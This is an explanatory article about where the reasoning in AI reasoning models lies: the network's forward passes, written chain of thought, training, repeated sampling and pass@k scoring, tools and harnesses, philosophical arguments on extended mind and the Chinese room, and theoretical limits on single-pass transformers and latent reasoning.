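# Which part of a reasoning model does the reasoning: the network, the written steps, the training, the search or the surrounding system

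## What is a reasoning model, and what happens when it answers?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to generate a long stretch of intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Reasoning models tend to do better than ordinary language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps. They are also slower and more expensive to run, because they have to generate the chain of thought as well as the answer.

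Every reasoning model starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, with no training aimed at reasoning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) illustrates the difference between base models and reasoning models with a made-up example. John is twice as old as Mary, Mary will be 10 in three years, and the model has to say how old John is now. A base model might answer 20, by associating "twice" with "10". A model that first writes down that Mary is now 7 gets to 14. Base models can also write such steps with the right prompt.

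In 2022, researchers showed that existing models could solve harder problems when the prompt included worked examples or simply told them to think step by step. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, leads a model to write out its steps without changing the model itself. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was trained to reason this way, using reinforcement learning that rewarded chains of thought ending in correct answers. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025, with comparable performance at a lower cost. As of 2026, commercial systems usually keep the reasoning text private, though the surrounding software can retain it from one step of a task to the next. They also have web search and code execution built in. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can divide a single task among up to 100 sub-agents. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large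 Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on what reinforcement learning adds to the base model and shows that the question is still disputed.

### One multiplication, token by token

Suppose someone asks a reasoning model for 17 × 24. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

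The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they determine how the network turns input into output. This model has about 117 billion of them in 36 layers. It uses only about 5.1 billion to process each token, because a routing step in each layer selects 4 of 128 blocks of weights. The weights don't change while the model answers.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. Each token enters as a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers in this model, and each layer replaces that vector with a new one that also takes in information from the tokens before it. These vectors are called hidden states. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A forward pass therefore produces a set of probabilities, not an answer or even a word. After the question about 17 × 24, the network might put most of the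 probability on an opening such as "17", some on "First" and a little on "408".

A short program then draws one token from that list. It has no learned weights, only settings. The main one is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw: if one token is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 81 times as likely at temperature 0.5 and only three times as likely at temperature 2. The drawn token joins the input, the network runs again, and the loop continues until the model generates a token that marks the end. In Xiao and Zhu's notation, with x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product of these single predictions:

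Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the loop produces "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", then "340 + 68 = 408", and finally the answer, 408. By the third line, 340 and 68 are already in the input, so the network only has to add them, which looks easier than multiplying 17 by 24 in one go. But the network may not depend on those lines. Xiao and Zhu point out that the decision may already have been made in the hidden states of the first few tokens, with a tidy derivation written afterwards.

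The network discards most of its hidden states after each pass. But every layer derives two vectors from each hidden state, a key and a value, which the network uses to draw on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The software stores these vectors in the key-value cache. This saves time, but the software could delete the cache and rebuild it from the weights and the text so far, and the model would continue with the same probabilities, apart from rounding.

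Later passes draw on the words written so far and, through the cache, on intermediate results from earlier passes. But each layer can look back only at what earlier tokens brought into that same layer, so layer 20 has no access to what came out of layer 36. In a standard network, a result from the top layer gets back to the bottom only through a sampled token, though some experimental designs feed the top vector straight back in as the next input. The token also carries less information than the vector it came from. If the model happens to sample "350" where "340" was far more probable, every later pass has 350 in its input, and the sum comes out at 418 unless a later token starts a correction.

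### The reasoning channel

The model generates its reasoning and its answer in the same loop, and formatting separates them. OpenAI's developer guide describes the format used by gpt-oss, in which every message from the model opens with a header that names a channel. The "analysis" channel holds the chain of thought, "final" holds the answer meant for the user, and "commentary" holds most calls to outside functions. The headers consist of special tokens from the same vocabulary, which the model generates like any other token. In the guide's example, a user asks for 2 + 2. The analysis channel contains "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." along with a restatement of the question, and the final channel contains the sum.

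An ordinary program reads the headers and sends each message to its destination. The software developer Armin Ronacher writes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that reasoning traces "really are just text" and that where they end up is a convention the model has learned. As evidence, he reports that some older models, when a developer switched their thinking off, wrote their working into a command-line tool instead and sent the output to a device that discards it.

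The text that users see under a heading such as "thinking" may be a summary of the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to display the analysis channel, which holds the raw chain of thought, because it can contain harmful material or repeat confidential instructions. It recommends showing a summary from a second model instead, and says OpenAI does this in ChatGPT. Ronacher guesses, plausibly, that other closed models work similarly.

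The amount of reasoning is also set in text. A line in the instructions before the conversation sets the level to low, medium or high, and a higher level makes the chain of thought longer on average. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, without tools, scored 56.3% at low, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The weights were the same at all three levels, so they alone cannot account for the 39.5-point difference between low and high. The written text alone cannot account for it either, because the model learned in training how to respond to the word "high".

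### Several attempts, and how to count them

In practice, a model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, what information is kept, which tools it can use and when it is called. The simplest thing a harness can add is to run the model several times on the same question. Because the sampling program draws at random, five runs on 17 × 24 might end in 408, 408, 418, 408 and 398, and a few lines of code can pick the most frequent answer. That code compares the answers outside the model, without changing the weights or improving any single chain of thought.

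Repetition makes it necessary to say what a score counts. Pass@1 is the average success of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. The usual way of estimating it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. For each problem they generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

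pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong, and the final score is the average over problems. With ten attempts, one of them correct, and k = 5, the formula gives 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate p and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, which here gives 41%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

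If a model's true chance p of solving a problem on each attempt is known and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. This rises quickly with k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so a problem it gets wrong nineteen times out of twenty usually counts as solved.

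The calculation holds for one problem at a time, and an average across problems can hide very uneven chances. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, 100 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them, but they solved 70.2%. Among three sample problems that Chen and colleagues print, the chance of success per attempt ranges from 0.9 down to 0.005. At 0.005, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 39% of the time.

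The other caution is that pass@k assumes an oracle that recognises a correct attempt whenever there is one. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt each. Using the test suite to pick from 100 attempts raised that to 77.5%. Picking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, solved 44.5%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the 33-point difference comes from how the attempt was chosen.

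### A calculator, some notes and a person

When the model can use a calculator, the harness handles the arithmetic, but the network still has to write the right expression and copy the result accurately. The model calls the calculator by generating text, an expression such as "17 * 24" in an agreed format, followed by a token that stops the loop. The harness runs the calculation, appends the result, 408, to the input and starts the loop again. In gpt-oss, the chain of thought up to that point stays in the input so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

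Tools raise scores on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b went from 50.4% without tools to 72.9% with them at low effort, and from 92.5% to 97.9% at high effort. OpenAI notes that the Python tool that comes with the model also keeps its state between calls. A number stored in one call is therefore available in the next, even if it appears in neither the weights nor the text.

Now the user asks for 17 × 25. Under OpenAI's rules for gpt-oss, the developer's software should have dropped the earlier chain of thought, because the model has already given its final answer to the first question. The new input contains the first question and 408, but not the lines with 340 and 68. Answering the first question did not change the weights either. To carry over those lines, or anything else the system is supposed to "remember" from one request to the next, the harness has to save them and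 put them back into the prompt.

Finally, a person checks the result. She knows that 17 × 25 is 425, subtracts 17 to get 408, and accepts the model's first answer. If the model had produced 418, she would have objected, and her objection would have entered the loop as a few more tokens of prompt. A correct second answer would be the model's work in one sense, but without her objection the wrong answer would have stood.

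The correct answer may therefore be partly due to the weights, the steps written before it, the reinforcement learning that made such steps likely, the comparison of several attempts, or the tools, stored notes and people around the model. In ordinary use most of these operate together, and readers can't tell from the finished answer which of them mattered. Which of them should be credited with the reasoning, and what evidence could decide it?

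## What does it mean to say that one part does the reasoning?

Saying that one part of a system "does" the reasoning can mean three things. It can mean that changing the part would change the answer (causal contribution), that the steps of the reasoning take place in that part (constitution), or that the part explains why the system can reason at all (origin). People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

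In the written solution to 17 × 24, the line "17 × 20 = 340" is probably a cause of the answer, since a wrong number there is likely to carry through. If the addition happens anywhere, it happens in the network, during the forward passes after the line, and not in the line itself. The model's habit of splitting 24 into 20 and 4 originated in training, which explains the split in a way that the line and those passes don't. The model was trained first on text by people who learned the method at school, and then perhaps on its own attempts, scored by an automatic check.

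If a calculator does the multiplication, which part constitutes the reasoning depends on the step in question, because the network decides to multiply and the calculator computes the product. The reasoning also has more than one origin, since the engineers who made the calculator reliable had nothing to do with training the model.

Causal contribution is the easiest of these claims to establish, but it is not very informative on its own. Cutting the power to the data centre also changes the answer, yet nobody would say the power supply does the reasoning. A useful causal claim specifies what someone changed, what they held fixed and how much difference the change made. Origin is harder to test this way. Some people would credit training with the reasoning, but training is over by the time the user asks a question, so nobody can remove it partway through an answer to see what happens.

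### Can notes and tools be part of the thinking?

Philosophers argued about constitution long before there were reasoning models, using people and their tools as examples. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They mention long multiplication with pen and paper, but develop the argument with Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or by pressing a button, which takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place.

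Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. This leads to the parity principle, under which a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if it would count as part of their thinking inside the head.

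Their other famous case concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. If Otto had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, even though nothing inside his head would have been different.

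Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily find the information in it, he trusts that information automatically, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. They consider the last feature debatable. For most people, the Internet would probably lack several of these features. Other people could qualify in principle, such as a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

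A chain of thought meets these standards well while the model is working on an answer, since it's in the input of every later pass. It meets them less well afterwards if the harness drops it before the next question. Notes that a harness puts into every prompt are much like Otto's notebook, while web search is more like the Internet example. The requirement of automatic trust is harder to apply, because a model that checks whether 17 × 20 is 340 would seem to be reasoning better than one that doesn't, yet it trusts that line less automatically than Otto trusts his notebook. Clark and Chalmers designed the conditions for beliefs, and the conditions don't fit working notes neatly.

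Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The mistake is to treat something as part of a process because it has a close causal connection to that process. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but isn't part of the muscle. They illustrate the fallacy with an imagined exchange in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician.

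Clark and Chalmers point out that a person's competence drops when they lose an external aid, just as it would if they lost part of their brain. This drop is evidence that the aid contributed causally. The same is true of any experiment that removes a component. If a model's score falls when researchers take away its calculator, they have learned that the calculator helped, but they still need a separate argument that it was part of the reasoning.

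Adams and Aizawa think the missing argument has to come from a theory of what makes a process cognitive, though they admit that psychology has no such established theory. They propose that cognition must involve non-derived content, that is, representations whose meaning doesn't come from a convention. The numeral "340" gets its meaning from a convention, so a process involving only written numerals would fail this test.

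It's less clear that the network would fail. Its hidden states owe a great deal to human conventions because it learned from human writing, but Adams and Aizawa discuss a similar case. A mental image of two overlapping circles can stand for overlapping sets only because somebody invented that kind of diagram. They reply that this is a fact about the image's history, like the fact that nobody pictured cars before there were cars, and doesn't make the image's meaning conventional. By the same reasoning, learning from human text wouldn't be enough to make the content of hidden states derived. This leaves open whether hidden states have any content of their own.

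Clark's best reply, in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, is a parody that asks why a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. It's absurd to say that a neuron thinks, but it can still be part of what enables the monkey to see. Coupling is supposed to determine whether something belongs to a larger system, and a pencil can belong to one without thinking. This answers the joke but leaves open how much coupling is enough, which is most of the question for a reasoning model.

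### The same answers from a different process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that two systems could give exactly the same answers even though only one of them is reasoning. He imagines programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party replies sensibly. The list is absurdly long but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this at each turn, using the whole conversation so far. To keep the personality consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

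This machine would hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence on display is the programmers'. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant but are no evidence that he can play chess.

Block denies that his argument credits every machine's intelligence to its makers. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. His conversation machine is different because somebody had already thought of every clever remark it makes. So a model's dependence on its training data doesn't show that the reasoning belongs to the data. It matters whether the model is repeating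 a worked answer or using a method it learned.

A correct answer to 17 × 24 doesn't by itself show whether a network calculated the product or retrieved it. A table of products for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would return 408 without multiplying anything. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 81 billion billion entries. Nobody could build it, so a system that handled arbitrary pairs of such numbers would almost certainly be calculating.

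The strongest practical reply to Block is that his machine is possible only in principle, so broad success on new problems is still good evidence about the process inside a real machine. Block can accept this, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour, and a counterexample in principle is enough to refute a definition. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. That requires a fault in the behaviour, but Block stipulated that every reply in the hour-long conversation would be sensible. His point seems to survive, though it has less force against systems that people can actually build.

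### The part or the whole

Even someone who knows the inner process fully could be looking at too small a part of the system. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for which symbols to hand back when he receives others. He matches the symbols purely by shape, but people outside take his output for the answers of a native speaker. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because he runs the program and doesn't understand the Chinese.

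Searle sets out the best-known objection, the systems reply. The man is only one part of the room, which also contains a ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and stores of symbols. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. The room is fairly similar to a reasoning model. The ledger corresponds roughly to the weights, the scratch paper to the chain of thought, and the man to the chip, which carries out the operations without being expected to understand the question about 17 × 24.

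Searle answers the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the ledger and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him. That last step needs more support, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A defender of the systems reply can say that the memorised program forms a second system within the man, one that understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle replies that this second system would know only that one squiggle follows another. He also objects that his opponents have no reason to believe in it except that the answers are good, which is the kind of evidence he is questioning.

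The complaint is fair, and the systems reply doesn't prove that anything in the room understands, but it does show that a whole can have an ability that its parts lack. For example, a network that can't solve a problem in one forward pass may be able to solve it in a loop of many passes. Even if Searle is right, researchers could still investigate the causal questions, for instance by measuring how much worse the room's answers become without the scratch paper.

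The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks people have focused on too small a part. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, he proposes treating a language model as the inner speech of a larger system, not as a candidate for general intelligence by itself. He argues that a pure language model, trained only to predict text, doesn't resemble an individual because it reflects the writing of millions of people with different views but has no lasting memories of its own, no stable goals and no imagination in which to try out new situations.

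Buckner draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that talking to themselves helps children solve problems. A child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which keeps the steps in order and directs attention to the right part of the lace. Buckner thinks a language model could coordinate other components in a similar way. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, one module describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model uses both reports to plan the next action. When a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one, which it could hardly have done without a report that the first attempt had failed.

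The strongest reply starts from Buckner's own concession that his description fits pure models such as GPT-3 better than later ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the AIME even without tools. It had no separate modules for memory, planning or imagination to coordinate, only one network and the text it had written. Competition mathematics therefore seems not to require most of the architecture that Buckner wants to put around the supposed inner speech. His proposal looks better for tasks that depend on perception, or on remembering what happened last week. He also notes that some people who report almost no inner speech can still reason, and he takes this as a reason to expect several routes to the same result.

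### What counts as reasoning at all

Perhaps no part of the system reasons, because what happens in it doesn't meet the definition. The philosopher Paul Boghossian gave a demanding definition in 2014, which Smithies quotes in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. A thinker infers something only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. This separates inference from association. A base model that outputs "John is 20" because "twice" often goes with "10" hasn't inferred his age.

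Experiments can test part of the condition. If researchers change 340 to 350 and the model still answers 408, the answer didn't depend on that line. If the model answers 418, the answer did depend on the line, but the experiment hasn't shown that anything took the line to support the answer. Writing "therefore" between the steps wouldn't show this either, because it would just be more text. The condition also assumes that a single thinker does the taking, and part of the dispute is whether a reasoning model contains one.

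The best reply is that people often fail to meet the condition too. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means having a further belief, then the thinker would seem to need another belief to connect that one to the conclusion, and so on without end. Smithies argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Boghossian later described a problem case in which someone remembers that it rained last night and immediately concludes that the streets are wet, apparently without considering whether the one supports the other. If that is an inference, the lack of such a thought in a network doesn't show that the network isn't inferring. The condition works better as a description of careful, deliberate reasoning.

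Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects on different grounds. The usual definitions describe reasoning as logical, systematic thinking, which Højer argues doesn't fit how language models work. Mathematically, a language model is a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes only the text so far, x, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training makes these probabilities match patterns in data, but it doesn't guarantee that the patterns obey logic.

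Højer suggests measuring how closely they do. Suppose t is a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as a rewording. The model's predictions before and after the change should then be close:

distance(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

The distance here is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and an ε of zero would mean that the rewording made no difference. Similarly, if y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model should give y a probability close to 1:

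κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A large ε or δ means the model is sensitive to things that shouldn't matter or applies the rule unreliably. Højer would drop the word "reasoning" and call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of predicting from data.

The proposed measure has a problem when the model writes out its steps. A model might start its working for 17 × 24 with "17" and its working for 24 × 17 with "24". The two predictions are then far apart, although both runs may end in 408, so comparing final answers would be fairer.

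A more serious problem is that a kernel describes only what goes in and what comes out. A pocket calculator is also a kernel, one that gives the right answer a probability of 1, and it contains a mechanism that follows the rules of arithmetic. Block's table and a working method of multiplication could share the same kernel. So being a kernel doesn't show that a language model lacks a logical mechanism. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out. Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee consistency, but people are inconsistent too. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant changes shouldn't affect a rational decision, but their work also showed that such changes often affect human decisions. Højer also accepts that writing out steps lets a model compute more, which is true whether or not one calls the result reasoning.

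### Why percentage shares can mislead

It would be convenient to avoid these arguments and simply say that the model did 60% of the work and the harness 40%. But percentages like these can go wrong even for causal contribution, the simplest of the claims. Suppose that someone tests a weak and a strong model, each in a plain and a rich harness, and gets these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
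|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 20 |
| Strong model | 30 | 60 |

Moving from the weak model in the plain harness to the strong model in the rich one gains 50 points. With the same scores, the model's share of that gain is 40% or 80%, depending on which part the tester upgrades first. If the tester starts with the model, the score rises from 10 to 30, so the model accounts for 20 points and the harness for the other 30. If the tester starts with the harness, the score rises from 10 to 20, and the better model then takes it to 60, so the model accounts for 40 points and the harness for 10.

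The two parts interact. The strong model alone adds 20 points and the rich harness alone adds 10, but together they add 50, so 20 of those points appear only when both are present. Perhaps the strong model can make good use of tools that the weak one wastes. These 20 points can't be divided between the model and the harness, just as the area of a field can't be divided between its length and its width.

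A common way to divide them is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for sharing the gains of cooperation among players in a game. It averages each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. Here the model gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and the harness gets (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. This method treats the parts evenly, and the shares always add up to the total. With two parts, it splits the shared 20 points equally. That is a reasonable rule for dividing credit, but the equal split comes from the rule, not from experimental evidence.

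The result also depends on what counts as one part. Suppose the rich harness consists of a set of tools and a memory, and neither helps without the other. If the tester counts them separately, there are three parts and six possible orders. The model adds 20 points in four of those orders and 40 in the two where it comes last. Counting the tools and memory separately therefore lowers the model's average from 30 to about 26.7 and raises the harness's credit by about 3.3 points, although the system and its scores are the same.

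The table is more useful for practical decisions than any of these averages. Someone with the weak model and the plain harness who can afford only one upgrade should buy the strong model, which adds 20 points, while the rich harness would add 10. For someone who already has the rich harness, the strong model adds 40 points.

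## How much can the network work out without writing anything down?

A network can do several steps of work before it writes a token, but its depth limits its serial compute, the number of steps it can do one after another. In gpt-oss-120b, every forward pass goes through the same 36 layers in sequence, whether the question is 17 × 24 or a page of logic. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

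A list of instructions such as "swap the second and the fourth" rearranges five cups in a row. A person working out the final order takes one step per instruction. A network that has to give the final order immediately has the same number of layers for ten instructions as for ten thousand. If it can write down the order after each instruction, it only has to apply one instruction at a time to the last order it wrote.

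### The limit on a single forward pass

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a version of this limit for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They compared a transformer with a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least (or at most) a set number of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

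The theorem places everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass inside TC0. Its main assumption is that the number of bits used for each value inside the network is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Ten bits are enough to number every position in a 1,000-token input, so a single value can identify any token but can't store a long input. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that fixed precision confines a single pass to AC0, a smaller class whose circuits can't compute a majority vote over a long input. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC0.

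The limit comes from each transformer layer's ability to process all the tokens of a text at once. This also makes transformers practical to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

Most computer scientists believe that hard problems lie outside TC0, but they haven't proved it. If they are right, no transformer can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations or tell for every map of one-way streets whether there is a route from A to B. Under a similar assumption, a transformer also can't track the five cups through arbitrarily long lists in one pass.

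### What written steps add

The theorem no longer applies once the model can read its own output. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic that they probably can't solve without one. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved more generally that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by generating t tokens. The tokens record what the machine has done, and the network reads them to work out what is currently in the machine's memory.

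The benefit depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

- A logarithmic number, on the order of 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, adds little at best. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that it would help with.
- A linear number, on the order of 1,000 tokens for the same input, is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Tracking the cups is a task of this kind, with 120 states, one for each possible order.
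- A quadratic number, on the order of a million tokens, is enough for the one-way streets.
- Any polynomial number gives exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, roughly by computing one gate per token. They also trained small transformers to compose permutations (the cup problem), square a number repeatedly and evaluate a circuit. Without written steps, the networks needed great depth or failed. Writing out the steps let networks with little depth do these tasks.

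Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) showed in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that once the number of written steps, r, is at least n, raising it to r^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, always makes some new problem solvable. For example, some problems need more than n steps but no more than n^1.01. Unlike the limits on a single pass, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

Earlier results could show that a larger budget of steps solves more problems only when the budgets were as far apart as r and r⁹. Le and colleagues proved the same for r and r^(1+ε) by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes a long computation short relative to its input. If r and r^(1+ε) steps could solve the same problems, padding would extend that equality to larger and larger budgets until r and r⁹ steps could also solve the same problems, which the earlier results rule out.

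### What the theorems leave open

These results describe what some setting of the weights could compute exactly and on inputs of any length. They don't show what training will find or what happens on questions of ordinary size. A network could handle the cups by combining the instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. That takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions, which would fit into 36 layers if each round took no more than three layers.

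Multiplication is also in TC0, so no theorem rules out a network working out 17 × 24 in one pass. If a trained model gets long multiplications wrong when it answers immediately, the more likely explanation is that it never learned a suitable method.

A network doesn't always learn to do what it could do in theory. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to say whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips. This problem is in TC0, so in theory a network can solve it without written steps. All the models were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, up to 10 flips. On series of 10 to 100 flips, the model that answered directly got 54.7% right, little better than guessing, and the model that wrote out its steps got only 12.4%. In theory, the second model had plenty of tokens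 to track the coin, but it hadn't learned a procedure that worked on longer series.

In a harder task, the models had to track several numerical variables. When trained on up to 40 operations and tested on up to 100, the model with written steps scored 87.8% and the one without scored 2.2%. This advantage depended on training with fairly long examples. When trained on only up to 10 operations, the model with written steps scored 6.8%.

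### Two facts in one pass

Suppose someone asks a model what year the author of *Frankenstein* was born, and it has to answer immediately. Its layers run in order, so the network must identify Mary Shelley before it reaches the layer that can recall her birth year, 1797. If it identifies her only at layer 30, and the weights that recall birth years are in layer 20, it can't use those weights because the computation has already passed them.

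Language models can sometimes combine recalled facts without writing down the intermediate step. Amos and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Yang and colleagues found that models could answer questions that need more than one recalled fact, and Biran and colleagues decoded the intermediate answer from the hidden states. If a model correctly answers that the author of *Frankenstein* was born in 1797, it might have associated the title directly with the year. Finding Mary Shelley in the hidden states makes it more likely that the model identified her first. Researchers could test this by replacing her representation with another author's and checking whether the year changes to match.

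Hidden states can also contain a coming word several layers before the output. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a chess model from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and examined it with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which tokens a hidden state is likely to lead to. At layer 28 of 40, the lens identified about 94% of the pieces the model was about to name. An older, simpler tool identified almost none at that layer. This shows that the network had settled on the piece by that layer, but it doesn't show how many steps of chess analysis led to the choice.

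Small models score much lower on multi-step problems when they can't write out the steps. In experiments by Amos and colleagues, a model trained to answer directly solved 34.1% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that usually take several steps, compared with 60.5% with a chain of thought. On two sets of questions that each depend on two facts, scores were 33.5% without written steps and 54.8% with them on the first set, and 31.9% and 43.1% on the second. Even small networks can clearly solve some multi-step problems in one pass, and larger ones may well solve more.

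### Feeding the hidden state back in

The theorems require results from one pass to reach the next, but not as readable words. Latent reasoning models try to get the extra serial steps without the text. The best-known design is Coconut, introduced in 2024, which works as follows:

1. The network reads the question in the usual way and produces a final hidden state at the last position.
2. Instead of drawing a token, Coconut uses this vector itself as the next input, where the token would have gone.
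3. The network runs again and produces a new vector, which becomes the next input. This repeats a fixed number of times.
4. The model then returns to generating ordinary tokens and gives its answer.

The fed-back vectors are called continuous or latent thoughts. The model first learns from full written solutions. The trainers then replace the written steps with latent positions in stages, while still training the model on the remaining text. They set no targets for the vectors themselves, because nobody knows what a good one looks like.

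Coconut's designers argued that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a token commits the model to one, so the model could explore many branches of a problem at once, as in a breadth-first search. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a related technique, Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a blend of possible tokens weighted by their probabilities. They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on AIME problems and compared its predictions after the blend with its predictions after each of the two likeliest tokens alone. The blend usually led to nearly the same predictions as the likeliest token. When a blend gave 60% of the weight to one token and 40% to another, traces of both appeared in the first few layers, but the more heavily weighted token dominated after that.

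This is good evidence against parallel search in ordinary models that receive blended inputs, but weaker evidence against it in Coconut, which is specially trained on its own vectors.

### Do models use their latent steps?

The evidence depends heavily on the task. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a small, early language model, on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model follows links between invented categories to decide which of two conclusions holds. When they removed the latent steps at answering time, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA.

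The fall on GSM8K could be partly due to the unfamiliar input, since the model had been trained to answer after latent steps. One variant of Coconut, whose training mixed in examples from other stages, improved from 30.8% to 39.1% when the latent steps were removed. But a second test suggests that the steps matter in arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues gave the model a different question and inserted the latent vectors from the original one. On GSM8K, this moved the output back towards the original answer, more than restoring the original question's positions did. It had no such effect on ProsQA.

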